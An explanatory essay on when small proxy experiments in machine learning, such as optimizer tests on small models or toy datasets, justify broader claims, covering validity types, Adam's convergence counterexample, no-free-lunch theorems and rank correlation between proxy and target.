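# Small proxy experiments in machine learning: what general claims they justify and how to judge whether results transfer

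## Proxy experiments and the claims made from them

A proxy experiment in machine learning is a small, cheap test that researchers use as evidence about something larger or more expensive. A team might try a new training technique on a model with a hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to decide how to train one with a hundred billion. Researchers first test most techniques this way, on a small dataset, a small model or a single demonstration application, and often make much broader claims for them. Whether such a claim holds depends on how the small setting relates to the large one and how carefully the researchers ran the comparison.

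### A new optimizer for a digit classifier

Suppose a researcher has invented an optimizer and wants to show that it trains a digit classifier faster. A digit classifier is a model that takes a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit and predicts which digit it shows. During training, the model makes predictions on thousands of example images, and a loss function measures its errors as a single number, the loss. The optimizer is the rule that changes the model's parameters after each batch of images to reduce the loss.

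The new optimizer is the *method*, a change to how someone builds, trains or uses a model. The *baseline* is the same system without the change, here the classifier trained with a standard optimizer. "Faster" means faster than the baseline, so a weak baseline alone can produce an impressive result.

A researcher needs a *benchmark* to compare results with other people's. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four parts as a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, so the field regards it as solved, and researchers dispute whether it is still a useful proxy. A good score on the evaluation images directly supports only the inference that the model will do about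 as well on new images from the same source, and only if the evaluation images are a large enough random sample and played no part in training. A claim about photographs or text needs further assumptions, with evidence for each.

Stanford HAI's *What is a Hyperparameter?* defines a *hyperparameter* as a parameter whose value someone sets before learning begins. The most important one here is the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, and it overshoots and may never settle if the rate is too high. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the images. Runs that differ only in seed end with different scores, and the spread of those scores is the *noise floor*.

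Adam, for years the default optimizer in much of deep learning, was first tested in a small experiment. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, trained logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on the 784 raw pixels of each MNIST image. They started every optimizer from the same initial parameters, searched a dense grid of hyperparameters and reported the best setting. Adam converged about as fast as an established optimizer with momentum, and both converged faster than the older Adagrad. Kingma and Ba then tested Adam on film reviews and larger neural networks. Optimizer papers still start with small experiments. Kumari, Kumar and Sushmitha (2026), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Study of a Novel Adaptive Learning Algorithm*, illustrate the advantage of their variant, C-Adam, with a linear classifier trained on 10,000 random points in a plane, a tenth of them deliberately mislabelled.

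### Why researchers do not simply run the real experiment

Testing a claim about large language models directly, by training one with each optimizer, is too expensive. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers make design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once. A careful comparison of two optimizers, with ten learning rates each and five seeds per setting, takes a hundred runs. Testing three values of a second hyperparameter as well brings the total to three hundred.

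Developing a model can take far more compute than training its final version. The research lab Kyutai logged 3,534 training runs while it developed the most novel parts of Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analyzed those logs in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* and found that design and hyperparameter tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and training the final models less than 4%. Most of the runs used little compute, and 13% of them accounted for nearly 89% of the total.

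Company spending follows a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Much of the rest went to experiments at various scales and to models the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars.

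Comparing models that other people have already trained is even cheaper than running proxy experiments. But König and colleagues explain that newer models tend to have both newer architectures and training data closer to the benchmarks, so a better score might come from either. In a small experiment, the researcher controls what changes and what stays fixed, which is the main advantage of proxies apart from their low cost.

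### Three things a proxy can replace

König and colleagues treat research on large models as attempts to approximate an ideal experiment that is infeasible to run. They borrow two terms from causal inference in the social sciences. The *treatment* is the change under study, such as a method, and the *outcome* is what the researcher measures afterwards. A proxy can replace the model, the treatment or the outcome.

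A *proxy model* is trained with the original recipe but far less compute, for instance with 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion. Researchers usually use a fixed rule to adjust settings such as the learning rate for the smaller size. Some keep the full parameter count and train on less text.

A *proxy treatment* is a change to the full model that takes less compute than the change the researcher wants to study. For example, a researcher may want to know what mathematical text contributes to pretraining, the long main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A direct answer requires training the model from scratch with the mathematics and again without it. A proxy treatment is to fine-tune a finished model on mathematics, in a short extra round of training that takes much less compute.

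A *proxy outcome* is a measurement that takes fewer resources than the outcome it stands in for. Researchers often record validation loss, the model's error on text held back from training, even though they care about performance on some task. Others score a model on a small part of a benchmark and estimate its score on the rest.

The digit classifier fits this scheme only loosely if the claim concerns language models. It still counts as a proxy recipe, but one from another family, with a different architecture, data and task. A result from it therefore has to hold across more differences than a result from a small language model would.

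### The effect of a method, and the gap that transfer has to cross

The same paper defines the effect of a method exactly. Let ψ (psi) be the training recipe, meaning everything about training that the researcher can control, from the architecture and data to the learning rate. Let a be the treatment and y the outcome. The effect, τ (tau), is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the treatment, y(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and E is the average over chance variation between runs. Suppose the digit classifier takes 50 seconds on average to reach 98% accuracy with the standard optimizer and 40 seconds with the new one. If y is training time in seconds, τ is 40 − 50 = −10, and the method helps because less time is better.

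The effect τ depends on the recipe, so an optimizer's effect may be different with another network or dataset. Here ψ′ is the proxy recipe and ψ is the *target*, the setting that the claim is about. The researcher can measure τ(a, y; ψ′) but wants to know τ(a, y; ψ). The problem of transfer is the gap between the two.

For König and colleagues a proxy recipe is externally valid only when the two are equal. Many decisions need less than that. A developer choosing an optimizer mainly wants to know whether the new one still beats the baseline at full size, and a result *transfers* when it does. (Transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for a new task, is a different subject.)

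*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the version of Adam that became standard for language models, with ten other optimizers on models of four sizes. To reach a given loss, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training text as the fastest alternatives at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. The small result fails the test of equality because the advantage shrank, but it passes the weaker test, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters, because the alternatives were still faster. An advantage that shrinks with size gives little reason for confidence about a model a hundred times larger.

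### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues separate four questions about any such experiment, and a result can fail on one while passing the other three.

*Statistical validity* concerns whether an estimate from a limited number of runs is close to the true average. Suppose the researcher trains the digit classifier once with each optimizer, and the new one finishes four seconds sooner. If finishing times with the same optimizer vary by six seconds from seed to seed, the four-second difference may be due to chance. Running more seeds would show whether it is, and takes very little compute on a digit classifier.

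A result has *internal validity* if the method caused the gain. Several papers had reported optimizers up to twice as fast as AdamW, and many of these papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The earlier comparisons had in effect varied both the optimizer and the quality of the tuning, and the papers attributed the whole gain to the optimizer. Giving every optimizer identical settings does not solve this, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best value of weight decay, a hyperparameter that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

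A recent result from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, shows how strong a tuned baseline can be. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 entries on nine training problems, and each entry had to use the same hyperparameter configuration for all of them. The second-place entry was named after a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it effectively plain AdamW.

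An effect found under one training recipe has *external validity* if it also holds under the recipe that matters. Data teams at frontier companies routinely use small models to choose training text for large ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 23 data recipes in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They ranked the recipes with a 125-million-parameter model at a common learning rate, then again with a 1-billion-parameter model whose hyperparameters they tuned separately for each recipe. The two rankings disagreed severely. Model size was not the only reason, since slightly raising the small model's learning rate reversed the order of two versions of one dataset.

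*Construct validity* is whether the researcher measured what the claim is about. "Trains faster" normally refers to time, but many papers count steps. An optimizer that does more arithmetic per step can need fewer steps and still finish later. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware and scores the time each entry takes to reach a target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues re-scored the entries by steps, those that do more computation per step did slightly better. The true shift may be larger, because entries that had run out of time still counted as failures. Rankings can also depend on the target. One implementation of Muon, an optimizer that transforms its updates with matrix arithmetic, ranked sixth with the official targets and first after the researchers relaxed them by 12%.

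### Which proxy puts which validity at risk

The table gives the main risk that König and colleagues assign to each kind of proxy, and the condition under which the proxy would be a perfect substitute. A prime marks the stand-in.

| What the proxy replaces | Example | Condition | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 billion parameters for 90 billion | τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ) | External |
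| The treatment | Fine-tuning on mathematics for pretraining on it | τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) | Construct |
| The outcome | Validation loss for task performance | τ(a, y′; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) | Construct |

A proxy experiment uses a smaller model but keeps the same treatment and outcome, so the research question stays the same. The researcher controls which runs receive the method and can do enough runs to average out the noise. However, small runs alone can't show whether the result holds for larger models, so researchers also need to train at least some larger ones. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's loss from small ones, are themselves claims of external validity. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, so experiments on smaller models can't detect them.

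A researcher who uses a proxy treatment or outcome studies the target model itself but may answer a different question about it. For example, privacy researchers often measure how much training data a model leaks by fine-tuning it on the data for several passes, whereas pretraining typically shows a model each document about once. Repetition increases memorisation, and models tend to forget what they saw early in a single long pass, so the fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate leakage. A developer who relies on them may give up performance for protection that the model did not need. Proxy outcomes can also mislead. Methods that predict a full benchmark score from a few questions fail for the strongest models, which are the ones a developer most wants to identify.

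The conditions in the last two rows are usually too strict to meet in practice. A fall in loss and a rise in exam marks have different units, so the two effects cannot be equal. A researcher can reasonably ask instead that the proxy measurement and the one it replaces rank the same option first.

A proxy that avoids a risk in principle may still run into it in practice. König and colleagues rate internal validity as largely safe for all three kinds, because a well-designed controlled experiment varies only the treatment. They add that the rating describes the strategy and does not guarantee that a particular study is valid. The comparisons against an under-tuned AdamW, for example, were set up as controlled experiments, but their results were misleading.

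Risks also accumulate when one experiment uses several proxies. A researcher who counts training steps on a digit classifier and then claims shorter training times for language models has measured τ(a, y′; ψ′) but made a claim about τ(a, y; ψ). The inference requires that fewer steps mean less time and that an advantage on digits carry over to text, and evidence for the first assumption does not support the second.

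## What kind of general claim a small experiment can support

A result on a digit classifier can be sound and still be poor evidence about language models. How much this matters depends on what the researcher claims, so judging the result starts with writing down the claim and the settings it covers. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from psychological testing in which the researcher defines the inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. Broader claims need stronger conditions, and researchers often repeat the steps several times before the claim and evidence match.

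### Five claims of different scope

"The new optimizer works" can mean at least five things.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the method can work somewhere | It can train a digit classifier to 98% accuracy | One success that others can repeat |
| Local: it beats the baseline here | It reaches 98% sooner than well-tuned Adam on these images | Several seeds per optimizer and equally careful tuning |
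| Trade-off: it gives up one thing for another in a stated way | It needs fewer steps, but each step takes longer as the network widens | Controlled experiments that vary one factor and measure both the gain and the cost |
| Majority: it beats the baseline in most settings | It beats well-tuned Adam on most image tasks | A defined population of settings, a fair sample of it and a neutral comparison |
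| Universal: it always beats the baseline | It beats Adam on every task | A proof, since no number of experiments is enough |

Small experiments are well suited to existence claims and local claims. They can also support a trade-off claim, because each run takes little compute and a researcher can therefore vary one factor many times.

The majority claim is much harder to support than it looks, because generalising from a handful of datasets requires knowing which population they represent. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, point out that nobody has defined such a population, so it is unclear what a comparison on real datasets measures. Significance tests do not solve this, because they assume random samples from a population of interest. The choice of datasets can also decide which method ranks first. Herrmann and colleagues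 cite a neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the metric and how the researchers combined the scores.

Herrmann and colleagues recommend that people who invented none of the methods, and who know all of them about equally well, run comparisons to a plan fixed in advance. Papers that introduce a method are seldom neutral in this way, and Herrmann and colleagues regard most of them as exploratory work that the field mistakes for confirmation. They point to a four-phase scheme from biostatistics, modelled on drug trials: a reasoned proposal for a method, evidence in a narrow setting, evidence across a wide range of settings, and finally enough study to know when to prefer the method and when to avoid it. A single small experiment belongs to the second phase.

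### From a win on the proxy to a win in the target

The usual argument from a small result to a large one has four premises:

1. The method won on the proxy.
2. The method caused the win.
3. The same cause operates in the target.
4. Nothing in the target outweighs it.

If all four hold, the method wins in the target.

The claim that a new optimizer beat another is false if the difference between them came only from the random seed. A claim that it trained faster is also false if it needed fewer steps but not less time.

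An experiment doesn't show that the method caused the win if something else also differed between the two systems, as in the comparisons with an under-tuned AdamW. A less obvious problem arises when a paper introduces an optimizer together with a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, and the improvement comes entirely from the schedule. The two together did cause the win, but the optimizer will add nothing in a target where the baseline already uses that schedule.

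The other two premises concern the target, and dropout shows how they can fail. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. This reduces overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. It also adds noise to the gradients, the slopes of the loss that the optimizer follows. Suppose dropout improves results on a small dataset by reducing overfitting. On a very large dataset, the model may barely overfit, so dropout has little to reduce, but the noise remains and can outweigh whatever benefit is left.

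A formula that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi (2019) uses in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, a paper about economic policy, makes this exact. If the effect of a treatment depends on some feature W of the setting, then

effect = b + g × W

where b is the part of the effect that does not depend on W, and g is how much each unit of W adds. For dropout, let W be the gap in percentage points between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. Suppose that b is −1, the cost of the noise, and g is 0.3. On a small dataset with a gap of 10 points, dropout improves accuracy by 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points. On a large dataset with a gap of 2 points, it lowers accuracy by 0.4. Dropout works the same way in both cases, but it wins in one and loses in the other.

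Khosrowi separates three levels at which a proxy and a target can differ. The value of W can differ, as in the dropout example. The coefficient g can also differ, and even change sign. For example, extra teaching may help pupils in one school system and harm them in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need it. Finally, the causal path can be missing, so that the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Adjusting for W is useful only if the other two levels match.

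A researcher who is 80% confident in each of the four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident in all four. If a premise fails, the method may still win in the target, but this argument no longer gives a reason to expect it.

### A one-parameter problem on which Adam fails

A single toy case can prove an existence claim or refute a universal one, but it can never establish a universal claim. For example, Kingma and Ba offered a proof that the average regret per step of their optimizer, Adam, shrinks to zero on convex (bowl-shaped or straight-line) losses. Regret is the total loss the optimizer accumulates minus the total loss of the best fixed parameter value, chosen in hindsight. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the proof and constructed a one-parameter problem on which the claim is false.

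The parameter x can take any value from −1 to 1. The loss is Cx at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and −x at all other steps, where C > 2. If C = 3, the losses over each cycle of three steps add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best value is x = −1.

Ordinary gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate α from x. The slopes are 3, −1 and −1, so x moves left by 3α and then right by α twice. Each cycle moves x left by a net α until it reaches −1.

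Adam divides each move by a measure of how large recent slopes have been. In the simplest version, which Reddi and colleagues use for this example, the rule is

v(t) = β₂ × v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) × g(t)²

x(t+1) = x(t) − α × g(t) / √v(t)

Here g(t) is the slope at step t, and v(t) is a running average of squared slopes. The hyperparameter β₂ controls how long that average remembers. (Full Adam also averages the slopes themselves, with a memory set by β₁, which is zero here.) Reddi and colleagues set β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 when C = 3. After a few cycles v settles into a repeating pattern:

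| Step in the cycle | Slope | v | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05α left |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76α right |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97α right |

Each cycle therefore moves x about 0.68α to the right, so x drifts to 1, the worst value, and stays close to it. The loss over each cycle is then 2 higher than it would be at x = −1, so the average regret stays near 2/3 per step.

The cause is Adam's short memory. The large slope raises v at once, which shrinks the move that slope should have produced. By the time the small slopes arrive, v has mostly decayed, so they produce moves of nearly full size.

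A β₂ of 0.1 is far lower than anyone uses in practice, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that a similar problem exists for every pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂, a condition that the usual settings satisfy. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, they used a slope of 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. It also did so when the large slope arrived at random, with probability 0.01 at each step. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the result to every choice of β₁ and β₂, with slopes never larger than 3 in size. They also proved it for variants, including AdamW and Muon.

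The original claim remains false no matter how many Adam runs succeed. The counterexample doesn't show how often Adam fails on problems that people care about, but it does identify rare batches with large, informative gradients as a condition to look for in a real task. Reddi and colleagues report that researchers had already seen adaptive optimizers perform poorly in such settings.

### Why Adam stayed in use

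Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix to Adam called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far so that the effect of a large slope does not fade. AMSGrad has stronger guarantees than Adam and did better on most measures in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Yet Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why Adam can work so well despite the counterexample from Reddi and colleagues. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas a practitioner tunes the settings for a fixed problem. Even if every setting has a problem on which Adam fails, every problem may still have a setting with which Adam works.

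In the one-parameter problem, if C stays at 3 and β₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.99, v barely changes during a cycle. The large slope then moves x about 1.56α to the left, and the two small slopes together move it 1.05α to the right, so Adam drifts left and reaches the best value. Making Adam fail at the new setting would require a different problem, for instance one with C closer to 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a fixed class of problems, Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ < √β₂. The threshold depends on the problem and rises as batches get smaller. They also trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. With a large β₂, the error was small for almost every β₁, but in one region where both were small, it was 1.4 times as high. The developers of GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and training worked well,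 even though these values satisfy the condition in the counterexample.

The guarantee covers only convergence to points where the slope is zero, which need not be the best ones, and Adam may only get near such a point when batches give conflicting gradients. Practitioners also do not know the threshold in advance. Still, the guarantee supports what they need, which is much less than the universal claim that Reddi and colleagues refuted.

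### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, is narrower than its popular version, from which some researchers draw a more sweeping conclusion. They argue that no algorithm is better than any other, so a win on one task is no reason to expect a win on the next.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these theorems with a person who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. On each morning, one of the two outcomes makes a rule's prediction right and the other makes it wrong. Every rule is therefore right on all three days in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time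 in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

The theorem for classification has the same structure. With two classes and a finite number of possible inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs it did not see in training, averaged uniformly over every possible relation between inputs and labels.

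The result depends on a uniform average, which treats every labelling of the unseen inputs as equally likely. Under that assumption, the training examples carry no information about the unseen labels, so learning is impossible. A person who had studied thousands of handwritten zeros and ones would still do no better than chance on the next image.

Real tasks have much more structure than random ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues this using compression. A dataset has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short computer program can produce it. Random data almost never does, since the chance that a program can shorten a random string by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. Yet Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of real image datasets, and of most of the tables they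 tried, using trained neural networks as the compressors. Networks designed for images also learned from tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, which have no spatial structure. Real datasets seem to share a kind of simplicity that suits neural networks.

The no-free-lunch theorem for optimization, where an algorithm searches for the input that gives a function's best value, has an equally demanding condition. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened version for a set of equally likely functions. All algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which input gets which value always produces another function in the set. Shuffling a smooth loss surface would destroy its smoothness, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical classes of problems are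 unlikely to meet the condition.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to assume a uniform distribution over problems, but adds that rejecting this assumption is not enough to determine which algorithm to choose. An algorithm does well when it matches the distribution of problems it is used on, and researchers have to argue for that match. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that does best on held-out data. Without some assumption about the problems, nobody can prove that this is better than choosing the one that does worst.

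Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution before anyone needs to answer a claim that all algorithms are equivalent. They accept the weaker result that, for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This rules out a universal winner across all conceivable tasks, but it does not affect a claim about most of, say, the language models that companies actually train. The theorem also applies to large experiments, so it does not count against small ones in particular.

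### Do trade-offs transfer better than rankings?

In the blog post *Which research results will generalize?*, the machine-learning researcher Roger Grosse (2014) argued that the nature of the trade-off between two algorithms generalises, but that results of the form "algorithm A beats algorithm B" probably won't. Datasets differ in size, complexity and labelling noise, and computing resources differ as well, and each of these can change which algorithm performs better. Dropout, for example, reduces overfitting but makes gradients noisier. A researcher who knows this can ask how a new dataset differs from familiar ones and adjust in the right direction.

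The formula b + g × W describes the trade-off, and a ranking gives only the sign of the result. With the invented numbers for dropout, the ranking reverses when the gap W falls below about 3.3 points, even though b and g stay the same.

Adam's history fits the argument fairly well. The one-parameter problem shows that a short memory can lose the information in a rare large gradient. Reddi and colleagues note that Adagrad avoids this failure by using all past gradients, but its learning rate can shrink so fast that it does poorly on neural networks. The same trade-off appears in real training. Zhang and colleagues recommend a higher β₂ when Adam does badly with small batches, and they cite studies in which this kind of change improved the training of language models. AMSGrad beat Adam on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not become the standard choice. That is weak evidence about performance, since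 people also stay with Adam because it is familiar and built into their software.

Other evidence is mixed. Some data recipes changed rank between a small and a larger language model, which supports Grosse's warning, but rankings of image classifiers have been quite stable across datasets. These findings can both be true because, when a method's gain is large compared with its drawback, b + g × W stays positive over a wide range of settings and the ranking holds. Grosse's warning matters most when the methods are close or the target is very different.

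Grosse also joked that if rankings did generalise, a single algorithm would rule them all. That looks less absurd now than it did in 2014. Goldblum and colleagues describe how one architecture, the transformer, has replaced specialised systems for many kinds of data.

The size of a trade-off can change too. Grosse mentions that graphics processors shifted the balance in favour of methods that rely on large matrix multiplications. These methods still do extra arithmetic in return for some other benefit, but the arithmetic now takes less time, so earlier measurements of the trade-off are out of date. A researcher who applies a trade-off in a new setting should measure its size again.

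The same post defends toy problems. A large system may take days or weeks to train, which leaves little time to find out why one version beats another. When Grosse and Joseph Lim were working on an object detector, they replaced one software package for training a standard classifier with another. Performance dropped sharply, even though both packages optimised the same objective, and Lim needed a week to trace the drop to a difference in when they stopped training. On a small dataset, researchers can track down such details and run the controlled experiments that identify a cause. Those experiments support the premise that the method caused the win, but they don't establish whether the same cause operates in the target.

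### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face the same gap when they test a substance on rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a difficulty he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers use a stand-in because they cannot easily study the target. To justify it, they need to know that it resembles the target in the ways that matter, but if they knew that much about the target, they would not need the stand-in.

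Khosrowi gives a simple version in which X causes Z and Z causes Y in the proxy. A researcher could find out whether X causes Y in the target by checking both links there, but would then not need the proxy.

One way out is to assume that results transfer unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this *simple induction* and considers it inadequate. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, his review of the book, Sean Trott points out that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers know least, because they know of no differences that might prevent transfer.

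Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher first works out the mechanism in the proxy, stage by stage, then compares the proxy with the target only at stages where an important difference is likely, preferably at a late stage that every effect has to pass through. If they match there, the researcher can infer that the earlier stages are similar enough without checking them all.

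Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that effect in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without deliberately exposing people to aflatoxin.

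Machine-learning researchers can try something similar. Adam's failure happens because rare large gradients fade too quickly from its running average. Researchers can check whether such gradients occur in a large model by recording gradients while they train it with their existing optimizer. This tests one stage of the mechanism and requires only some logging.

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works for predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had fallen ill, so researchers were looking for the cause of an effect they could observe. A policymaker usually wants to predict the effect of a policy that nobody in the target population has experienced, and the late stages of the mechanism may not be observable until someone tries the policy. In that case, existing statistics about the target, which economists prefer to use, cannot show whether the mechanisms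 match.

The objection applies to machine learning, where developers normally want a prediction. Gradients recorded under the old optimizer may differ from those the new one would produce. Unlike most policymakers, developers can try the method on the large model for a short part of training. But a short run cannot reveal an effect that appears late, and a complete run with each optimizer would make the small experiment unnecessary.

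The comparison also depends on choosing the right stages. If the target has a path from cause to effect that bypasses the compared stage, the two systems can match at that stage and still behave differently. Trott considers it an open question how widely the method works in biology beyond the aflatoxin case, and expects more difficulty in the social sciences, where mechanisms are harder to identify and systems are less stable.

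Even a successful comparison mainly shows that a cause operates in the target, and much less about how strong it is. In the aflatoxin studies, human cells showed more of the relevant DNA damage than rat cells did, so the effect in rats might serve as a rough lower bound for humans. Trott notes that the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells in living animals, which weakens even that inference. A developer choosing an optimizer needs a better estimate than a rough lower bound, because the optimizer's drawbacks can outweigh a real gain.

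## Choosing a proxy that resembles the target where it matters

A proxy always differs from its target, but many of the differences are harmless. Suppose a team wants to choose an optimizer for a large language model by testing several on a small one. The small model will have a much higher loss, but that doesn't matter if the optimizers rank in nearly the same order on both models. The rankings are more likely to match if the task is hard enough to give the optimizers clearly different scores and contains the structure that the better ones exploit.

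### Measuring whether the order carries over

A *rank correlation* measures how far two settings put the same methods in the same order. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The most common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks in the two settings. Here are invented losses for five methods that a team has trained at both sizes:

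| Method | Loss, small model | Loss, large model | Rank, small | Rank, large | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.10 | 2.41 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.14 | 2.38 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.21 | 2.47 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3.25 | 2.55 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3.38 | 2.52 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

That is a high correlation, but a team that trusted the small model would have chosen A, and B is better at full size. Spearman's formula treats a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom, so the team should also record how much worse the proxy's winner is at full size than the best method there. Here the gap is 0.03 in loss. The correlation also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a sixth method that came last in both settings would raise ρ to 0.89 without making the proxy any better at choosing among the original five.

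Five methods are also very few. Of their 120 possible orders, 8 have a correlation of 0.8 or more with the target's order, so a useless proxy would do this well about one time in 15. If losses vary by 0.03 from seed to seed, even the order of A and B is uncertain.

The calculation requires results from the target, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. In practice, a team measures the correlation on methods it has already trained at both sizes and assumes the correlation will hold for the next method. This is reasonable if the next method is of the same kind. A high correlation for optimizers is little evidence that the proxy will rank data recipes correctly, since their ranking can change even between two fairly small models.

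### A proxy can be tiny and still hard

If every method scores about the same on a proxy, their ranking is mostly noise. MNIST has 10,000 evaluation images, so a model with 99.87% accuracy gets 13 wrong, and a method that improves on it by 0.05 percentage points classifies five more images correctly.

MNIST is a weak proxy for comparing models because it is easy, which has little to do with its size. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) introduced MNIST-1D, whose examples are 20 times smaller than MNIST's but separate different kinds of model much more clearly. A linear model classifies 32% of them correctly, a simple nonlinear network 68%, and a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns at every position, 94%. According to a later version of the paper, *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, each example has only 40 numbers and the default training set has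 only 4,000 examples. Researchers can still use the dataset to study effects such as deep double descent, in which a model's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

Difficulty alone does not make a proxy informative. BIG-bench is a collection of hundreds of language tasks, and developers often test new models on a smaller set of difficult ones called BIG-bench Hard. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used 56,143 past results to look for the subset that best predicts a model's scores on the remaining tasks. They found a subset that was as informative as BIG-bench Hard but a third of its size. Subsets of varied tasks did well, probably because a second task of the same type adds little information. The predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar models and tasks. They explained about 95% of the variation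 in scores when Ye and colleagues held out random results, but 86% when they held out whole families of models together with whole tasks.

### Keeping the structure that the method exploits

A method works by exploiting some feature of the setting. A convolutional network exploits the fact that a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so a proxy dataset in which every shape sits in the same place would hide its advantage. For an optimizer, the relevant features include how much data the model sees and how long it trains.

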